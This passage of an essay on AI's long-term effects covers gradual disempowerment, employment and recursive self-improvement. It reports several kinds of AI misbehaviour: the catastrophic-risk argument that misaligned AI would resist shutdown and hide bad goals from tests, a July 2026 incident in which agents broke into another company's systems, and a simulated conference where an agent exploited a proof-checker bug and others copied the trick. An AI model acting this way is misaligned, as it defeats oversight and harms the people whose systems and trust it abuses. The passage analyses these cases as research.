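Mogensen also uses MacAskill's method against MacAskill's own second argument, which implies that people today are more influential than anyone before them. At least 100 billion people have lived, so by the same reasoning the prior for being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. If ordinary historical evidence can overcome those odds, low priors are less of an obstacle than they appear. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a different prior that favours people who live early in history. MacAskill replies that its results depend too much on which group of people one counts, and that it would place the most influential people in the past.

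Some of the evidence that we live at an unusual time is easy to check. Humanity still lives on one planet, which would be true for very few of the people who ever live if it went on to settle the galaxy, and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. MacAskill accepts that both facts should considerably raise the probability that our time is unusually influential. He also thinks it quite possible that the people with the most influence will live at some point in the coming few millennia, but he doubts that they are alive now.

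MacAskill's definition is also harder to satisfy than the ordinary idea of a turning point. The first farmers changed the course of history, but none of them could have known or planned this, so by his measure they had little influence. Human-level AI could be as important as farming even if no donor today knew how to improve the outcome. His argument is strongest against the claim that a few decades around the arrival of AI will settle everything that happens afterwards.

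### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

One way in which AI could have permanent effects is by shifting power away from ordinary people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system trying to seize control. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work.
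2. AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for that work, and firms and governments that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
4. A loss of influence in one area will spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

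The case is clearest for governments, which have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff the offices that apply the law. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. AI that generated most of a country's income, watched for unrest and controlled its weapons would remove these checks, even if elections continued as before.

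Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income but no longer steer the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI with oil. Many countries with large oil revenues have done little for ordinary citizens, since their governments do not depend on those citizens for tax. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to stop investing in people for the same reason. They also fear that whoever holds power when AI arrives would keep it, because talent and hard work would no longer help anyone else rise.

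### Countries that did not depend on everyone's work

Oil states are a partial test of the argument. Equatorial Guinea fits it well. Oil raised its average income to among the highest in Africa, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Norway, by contrast, had been a democracy for decades and already had a national insurance system when it began pumping oil in 1971. It kept both, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident. But Norway never stopped needing its workers, who still pay taxes and produce most of its output.

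Qatar is a closer match for a society in which citizens do not need to work. Its citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population and receive free health care and schooling without paying income tax, but they cannot vote their ruler out. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Qatar also poses a problem for their theory, because foreigners do nearly all the work and receive far less than the citizens. Being needed has not protected these workers, partly because employers can easily replace any one of them and partly because they have no political standing.

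Retired people are another counterexample. Rich democracies spend around 8 percent of GDP on public pensions for people who mostly no longer work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to need pensions themselves.

These cases count against the claim that governments abandon people as soon as they stop needing their work. Citizens have kept generous support where they could vote for it, and sometimes where a ruler thought their loyalty was worth paying for. But all these governments still needed human soldiers, police and officials, so none could have ignored its citizens entirely. History therefore doesn't show what a government would do if AI could fill those roles too.

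People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although technology has often provoked political conflict. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, and that this disruption could delay or redirect its development.

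Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but doubt that people could coordinate it while AI companies were gaining influence over politics and culture. Who is right may depend on timing, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. People therefore have the most leverage early, when the harm is hardest to see. If wages fall before jobs disappear, as in the example of the 14 workers, voters would have a reason to act while the economy still depended on them. But if growth and government payments kept everyone comfortable, people might not notice what they had lost until a strike would no longer work.

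### The argument for catastrophic risk

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Another argument concerns systems that do not. Good himself had attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In its short form, the argument for catastrophic risk is:

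1. Developers will build AI that is far more capable than people and that pursues goals.
2. They may fail to give it goals that people would accept, and may not discover the failure in time.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so such a system would have reason to resist human control.
4. A system far more capable than people could succeed, and people might never regain control or might not survive.

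The second premise matters most. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training and then test it, but models with different goals can behave equally well in a test. An honest employee and one waiting for a chance to steal may behave identically while the manager is watching. Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. According to MacAskill, almost two thirds of that risk comes from superintelligence with the wrong goals, which makes the risk from AI about one in ten. These figures are personal judgements.

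The main objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers will find and correct bad goals in systems too weak to do lasting harm. Thorstad's doubts about explosive self-improvement support this. So does the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, since people found out and civilisation survived. But the incident also shows that developers had not yet solved the problem of bad goals. The objection also depends on dangerous faults being visible in weaker systems, and on companies stopping to fix them while rivals press ahead. Slower progress would lower the risk considerably, but it would not help with faults a system could hide.

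### Handing over decisions one at a time

People could also lose control by handing AI one decision after another, without any system resisting them. Kulveit and colleagues think that politicians who keep the power to make laws may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean.

Suppose a health service lets AI decide which patients to treat first, because it saves more lives than doctors do. Elected politicians can still change the rules. After 20 years, though, there may be no working doctor who has ever made such a decision, and the politicians would have to ask another AI system whether the first one was doing it well. Kulveit and colleagues worry about thousands of choices like this one, each sensible at the time. Whether people remain in charge would then depend less on who has the legal right to overrule the AI than on whether anyone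 still knows enough to use that right.

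## Which work would stay with people

If AI made mental work cheap, people would have to earn their living from what machines still could not supply. The main candidates are physical work, services that customers want from a human being, checking what AI produces, and tasks that nobody has invented yet. These differ greatly in how many people they could employ and for how long.

### Physical work

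Dingel and Neiman estimate that about 63 percent of American jobs, accounting for 54 percent of wages, cannot be done entirely from home. These figures overstate the share of work that is physical, because they include shop managers and others who mainly deal with people.

Robots improved quickly in late 2026. In November Google DeepMind reported that humanoid robots at two Mercedes-Benz plants succeeded 96 percent of the time at picking metal brackets out of bins and sorting them into the order the production line needed. The test was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The same model succeeded 93 percent of the time at closing a toolbox, 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*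 (2026). Even 96 percent may be too low for a factory, because a robot that placed each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time would fill a tray of 20 without a mistake only 44 percent of the time.

General language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten household and factory tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only its notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into a washing machine.

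Results with real robots are lower but rising fast. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time in a test of 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times with a two-armed robot, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 19.6 percent of the time two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Cost is a larger obstacle than these scores suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in another test with real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 each. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $1 for the same three minutes.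 If compute costs also fell by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the computing would cost less than the person within two years. But the projection rests on three months of data, and most of the gain came from two models. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks a year from now.

These tests use short tasks chosen in advance. They leave out lifting a frightened patient, working on a wet roof and finding a fault behind a wall. The published results do not show whether a robot could work a full shift without help. The startup Weave already uses robots to fold laundry, but its staff step in remotely when a fold goes wrong, according to Clark in *Import AI 447*.

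If physical work stayed with people, their pay would depend heavily on where the former office workers went. In the earlier example, cognitive work earns 25 percent of income, other labour 35 percent, and machines and buildings 40 percent, with an elasticity of 0.5. If cognitive work became free and nobody changed jobs, wages in physical work would rise by 78 percent. If all the office workers moved into physical work and did it equally well, those wages would fall by about 7 percent, even though output would rise by two thirds. Electricians would therefore gain most if their trade took years to learn.

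The figure to watch is the full cost of having a robot complete a task on an ordinary building site or hospital ward, including the robot, its failures and the people who deal with them. A high success rate in a laboratory is a poor guide to that cost.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Starbucks spent years automating its cafés to save labour, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that hospitality and details such as handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay. The economist Alex Imas uses this case in *What will be scarce?* to argue that people will spend more on human service as they grow richer. Teaching, nursing, childcare, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, close to a third of all workers. Many of these jobs are also physical.

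Imas has tested part of this idea in experiments. In one study with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to one made with AI, perhaps because people assume that AI could make another.

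The 44 percent is a premium for owning something exclusive, not for human work. Most of the 50 million workers do not sell anything exclusive; a patient, for example, does not value a nurse more because other patients have to go without one.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the opening of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers rated the story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they were willing to pay just as much, and do just as much work, to finish it. Yet almost 40 percent later said they would have paid less for AI writing. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people say they prefer human work.

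Columbia Business School describes experiments in which participants generally could not tell paintings from AI imitations. It suggests that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's. That requires trustworthy labels, since a seller who passed off AI images as human work could charge the same premium.

Better AI would remove some of the preference for human workers. Someone who hires a human tax adviser because software makes mistakes will stop doing so when the software becomes reliable. The preference is more likely to last where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as with a live concert or a priest's visit.

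The low price of AI is a separate problem for human workers. Suppose an hour with a human therapist costs $150 and an equally good hour with AI costs $1. A client willing to pay 44 percent more for a human would pay only $1.44. The therapist would keep only clients willing to pay an extra $149 an hour for a human. People ten times as rich as today might well pay that much, and American household spending offers some support for this. The richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

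Philip Trammell, replying to *What will be scarce?*, points out that the rich have probably always spent more on human performers than the poor have. Society is now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet it spends almost nothing on human performers, largely because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI would speed up such inventions. Trammell's objection is convincing about the share of income that would go to human service, but the total amount spent on it could still grow if output rose fast enough.

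Sales records would be better evidence than experiments, provided they came from markets where AI was as good as people, much cheaper and clearly labelled. If human providers kept their share of spending in such markets for several years as AI prices fell, Imas's case would be much stronger.

### Checking and taking responsibility

A firm whose AI drafts a thousand contracts a day still has to check which ones it can sign. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such checking will limit growth once thinking is cheap. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people's limited time and experience. They note that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds.

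The comparison gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does it and people check it, such as a short program | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked, such as for a ten-year investment plan |
| Hard to automate | People do it, such as restoring a painting | People do it and others have to trust them, such as choosing which young scientist to support |

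Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people may bear much of the cost of its mistakes. Using one AI to check another could give false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

They expect pay for work that can be measured to fall towards the cost of compute, however much training the work requires. People who verify results or accept liability for them would earn more. But the value of a check depends on the losses it prevents. Suppose a mistake in a contract costs $10,000 and AI makes one mistake in every 50 contracts. A lawyer who catches every mistake saves the firm an average of $200 per contract. If AI's error rate fell to one in 500, the same check would be worth $20. Checking therefore stays well paid only if the cost of a mistake rises as fast as the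 error rate falls, which could happen if firms gave AI longer and more important tasks.

Liability would also provide less work than it seems to. Someone has to pay when a bridge fails, but an insurer with large reserves and a small staff can do that, so most of the reward might go to owners of capital. Laws that require a doctor's or engineer's signature would preserve more jobs. Imas regards monitoring AI as only a transitional occupation.

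There may also be too few people able to check. Experts learn by doing routine work, which is what firms automate first. They can also weaken their own position by recording what they know, because developers can train AI on the records. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could practise with AI simulations instead. Clark finds the paper full of interesting ideas but suspects that AI wrote some of its economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than for support. (Its acknowledgements thank four chatbots.)

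Researchers could test the central claim by planting errors in an AI's work, having human experts, the same AI and a different AI look for them, and comparing how many each finds and at what cost. If the different AI found nearly all of the errors, human checking would not stay scarce for long.

### When AI does most of a job

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains when this would happen, using Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product.

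In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time and several tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose a lawyer has nine hours for a case and spends three each on documents, drafting and strategy, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The case is worth 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If software handles the documents equally well, the lawyer can spend four and a half hours on each of the other tasks, and the case is worth 3 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 61.

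Automating the next task is now harder to justify. At the start, software had to match 1.33 hours of the lawyer's work to take over one task. To take over drafting as well, it has to match 2.25 hours, because the lawyer now does drafting better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that measures that only count the tasks AI can do overstate how many workers it will replace.

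The law firm could also keep the old quality and manage with a third fewer lawyers. Its choice depends on whether clients will pay for better work or bring more cases. The White House Council of Economic Advisers is a likely example of a staff that would shrink. Jason Furman, who chaired it under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could do most of what its staff of 35 did. The chair would still brief the president and testify to Congress, but Furman thinks AI could do 95 percent of his own first job there. The remaining jobs would matter more, but young economists would have fewer places to learn how to do them.

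Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found that accounting software removed the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so fewer people qualified for what was left and wages rose. Inventory systems removed the harder parts of warehouse work, which opened the jobs to more people and lowered wages. To tell which is happening in an occupation, economists would need records of how workers spend their time, the quality of their work, pay and employment before and after adopting AI. The O-ring effect protects workers only while some essential part of the job needs them.

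### New tasks

Autor and co-authors found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in occupations that did not exist in 1940 (cited in Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). Few people in 1940 could have predicted work in software or solar power, so the fact that nobody can name the jobs of 2080 is weak evidence that there will be none.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, offer a reason why new work for people might keep appearing. In their model, automation takes old tasks from people while inventors create new ones that people do better than machines. When automation makes labour cheaper, inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable, which helps the creation of new tasks catch up with automation.

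But AI could do the new tasks too. People used to get new work first because they could learn it long before anyone had built a machine for it. An AI system that learned new work as quickly as a person would remove that advantage, and its owner could copy the system as soon as it had learned the work.

How long people keep new work matters as much as how much of it appears. If new occupations appeared steadily between 1940 and 2018, they took over a little more than 1 percent of employment each year. At that pace, new work would employ about 38 percent of today's workforce at any one time if people kept each new kind for 40 years, but about 2 percent if they kept it for two years. Even if AI made new kinds of work appear ten times as fast, they would employ only about a fifth of the workforce if people kept each one for two years.

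Workers with the right skills might earn high wages during those two years, but they would have to keep retraining and would have little time to earn back what they spent on learning each new skill. Economists could measure the lead as the time between a new job title's first appearance in advertisements and the point when AI can do the work at a lower cost. History would be a reasonable guide to future employment if that interval stayed at a decade or more as AI improved, but if it fell to months, the 60 percent figure would be of little use in predicting what comes next.

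## Whether AI research would speed itself up

How long people keep any of this work depends partly on how fast AI improves after it matches them. AI research is itself cognitive labour, so an AI system that did it as well as human researchers could help build a better system, which could do still more research. Good assumed in his argument about the last invention that this loop would speed up, but it could also slow down.

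### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and doubling its ability doubles the research it does each month. The first doubling takes a year. The second needs more work because AI has already found the easiest ideas, but AI now works twice as fast. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the first, it takes 12 × 1.5/2, or nine months. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months.

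| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 3 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 13 years |

In the first row, all the doublings that follow would fit into another 11 months, so something outside the example would have to stop them. In the last row AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of ability raises research output by more than it raises the work needed for the next doubling. In the earlier notation the work grows by a factor of 2^β each time, so β has to be below 1. (The economy-wide models can accelerate at any β because rising output buys more machines, whereas here the number of computers is fixed.)

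In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this condition. They point out that AI could do all AI research without meeting the condition, so progress could still slow each year. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the research, if AI helped enough with the rest.

### How quickly research gets harder

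The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Charles Jones, which measured the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research mentioned earlier. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. A loop in which each doubling also doubles the amount of research can accelerate as long as that increase is below 100 percent. Chip research was not such a loop, because doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the research.

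Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, though they think it has been rising. This estimate is based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which are hard to check, so the true figure could be above or below 15 percent.

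*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the loop to an epidemic. The loop's reproduction number is the boost research gets from better AI divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues' figures would make this number 9/15, or 0.6. A gain of 10 points would then lead to 6 more, then 3.6, and so on, and the total would never pass 25. If the number were above 1, each round of gains would be larger than the last.

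A single company's reproduction number may be lower than the whole industry's, because companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither's research would accelerate alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough for acceleration.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need compute both to think and to test their ideas. If experiments are a weak link, more thinking helps only a little. Unlimited AI researchers might at most double the pace of work if the compute for experiments stayed fixed, as with unlimited design in the earlier example of a firm.

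Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, looked for this bottleneck in 2025 using data on four leading AI labs, and got opposite results from two versions of their model. Researchers and compute could easily replace each other in the first version, but not in the second, which took into account that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models.

The second version better describes work at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so a lab with the same computers could repeat last year's experiments three times. But the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. A lab that had to test its ideas at that scale could run fewer tests each year unless it bought more computers. Better researchers might need fewer tests,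 or find ways to learn more from small ones.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much faster AI would have to make staff work before overall progress doubled. Anthropic has said that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which implies staff working about 40 times as fast as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8. If progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, staff working four times as fast would speed up progress by about 30 percent on Anthropic's figure, 60 percent on the AI Futures Project's and 80 percent on Redwood's.

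Development time also limits the speedup. In Burtsev's model, an improvement speeds up research only after the lab has trained and tested the next system. However much compute the lab has, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year.

### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

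Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. Claude's share of the progress may differ from the share of the work it led. If the work Claude led took no human time and staff moved to the rest, they would get through the rest about a third faster.

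Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added in September, according to Infobae (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered an earlier figure of 8 times. He concluded that if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

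Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude did at least as well 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even so, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without human help.

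The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On that estimate, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

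These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", while one indicator in its private report implied a factor of 1.97.

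### Proofs, security flaws and faster algorithms

AI's most famous discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

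Earlier that year AI had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the 21st century in 1998. These results make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know how to do. They say less about how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, compares discovery rates before and after January 2026 in several fields:

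| Field | Example | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 39 by early August, against 6 in all of 2025 |
| Mathematics | Problems solved from well-known lists | Probably faster, but hard to measure |
| Algorithms | Training a small language model as fast as possible | No clear change |

The number of discoveries can grow faster than the number of important ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known security flaws grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10 percent, though exploits can take months to appear.

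The last row matters most for self-improvement because it is a small-scale version of AI research. Contestants train a language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, and anyone can check the result quickly. Together with earlier work, they have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019. AI had made five contributions by August, which accounted for a fairly small share of that progress. The chess engine Stockfish has likewise improved at a steady rate since 2013, with only one small change credited to a language model.

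Discovery therefore does not accelerate just because results are easy to check. Labs may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and people have spent far more on searching for security flaws than for better algorithms. AI may also not have been good enough yet. One of the algorithm records that had barely moved by August, the exponent of matrix multiplication, fell soon afterwards. This exponent measures how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, about 0.12 below the old record, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The algorithms behind earlier records were too slow on grids of practical size to be useful, so a better exponent does not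 by itself make AI cheaper to train.

### Fields that need experiments

A computer can reject thousands of wrong proofs a day at little cost, and AI can learn from each rejection. Biologists have no machine that can test a thousand promising drugs as quickly or cheaply. Genewein and colleagues note that AI may propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but that the speed of the chemistry still limits how quickly it can be confirmed.

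AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how much it depends on slow experiments. Many of its experiments run entirely on computers and finish within hours, which should help AI improve quickly at them. But testing whether a method that works in a small model also works in the largest ones can take a training run of several months. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it can supply the reasoning, but that success does not shorten the training run.

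Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve rapidly at "narrow" abilities, such as making training more efficient, without getting much better at most economically valuable work. Such a loop could produce an AI that is superb at AI engineering but no better than a good nurse at calming a patient. METR's result does not rule this out, because it measured progress on well-defined tasks.

### Routes to superintelligence

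Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and self-improvement is one of them. The routes can operate at the same time, and progress on one can help the others.

| Route | How it could work | What could slow it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scale | Larger models, or human-level AI running in huge numbers at high speed | High-quality text may run out this decade; chips, power and money may fall short | Data from simulations; income from AI |
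| New methods | A replacement for today's large pretrained networks | Nobody can predict when one will appear | AI that helps look for it |
| Groups of agents | Many systems divide up the work, like a research institute | Identical copies may gain little from specialising | Very fast communication between agents |
| Self-improvement | AI improves the code, data and organisation of later systems | Harder ideas, slow experiments, unreliable tests | Better choice of experiments; AI that writes new tests |

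An AI system can improve itself without a new algorithm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by searching ahead for better moves than its network would have picked without searching, then training the network to pick those moves directly. The next search then used the improved network. Models that reason at length before answering may already supply training data for their successors in a similar way.

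For AI research to speed itself up, there must be a reliable way to test whether each new model is better. In chess the rules determine who won, but no comparable test exists for general ability above the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which one AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread among the agents, although some tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Training a lab's next model on these fake proofs would have made it better at cheating.

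Another possible limit is that AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if this kept each system near the human level, large groups of systems might still go far beyond it.

People who expect AI research to speed itself up think the growing difficulty of research may slow it only slightly. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This argument is convincing for the thinking part of research, as long as investment keeps rising, but it does not cover experiments.

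### What would show acceleration

Rapid progress alone would not show that AI was speeding itself up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. A single invention or a large purchase of chips can raise the pace for a while without starting a feedback loop. Burtsev also shows that a loop that has only just passed the threshold looks much like ordinary progress at first. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

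The clearest sign that AI research was speeding itself up would be progress that kept getting faster without faster growth in compute or staff. If a lab's algorithms doubled in efficiency after eight months, then seven, then six, while its computers and workforce stayed the same, that would be the accelerating loop in the first table. Intervals of eight, nine and ten months would mean the loop was fading. Since no leading lab keeps its computers and workforce fixed, outsiders would need to know how much each contributed to progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms' efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

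Labs could also test the loop directly by giving similar teams the same research problems, compute and deadline, but having each team use a successive generation of AI. The loop would still be below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if each point on the capabilities index raised the teams' output by 9 percent, but well above it at 20 percent.

Some convenient measures of AI progress would miss part of a speedup. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs limit their pace partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If AI mainly improved reinforcement learning, pretraining loss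 could follow its old trend while models' abilities rose much faster.

The doubled pace that METR found is compatible with both a feedback loop that fades and one that doesn't. A second doubling within a year or two, with compute growing no faster than before, would be much harder to explain if the loop were fading.

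## What AI has done to output, jobs and pay so far

AI may have doubled the pace of research at one of the companies that build it, but its effects on the rest of the economy are much harder to find. By late 2026, AI was helping people finish many tasks faster and completing some whole projects by itself. Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI were falling behind others their age. National employment and output showed no clear break from past trends.

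### Experiments with single tasks

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give AI to some workers and not to others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that productivity gains usually range from 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and from 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. Tawil reports that in a trial at Procter & Gamble, employees working alone with AI matched teams without it at developing product ideas.

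The gains are probably smaller in workplaces than in controlled studies because researchers can choose a task that suits AI and stop timing when the draft is ready. In an office, someone still has to check the draft, get it approved and fit it in with everyone else's work.

Some workers get slower when they use AI. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers on software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

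### AI working alone

Two tests measure how well AI does paid work without a person's help, and they give very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. Expert judges compare an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

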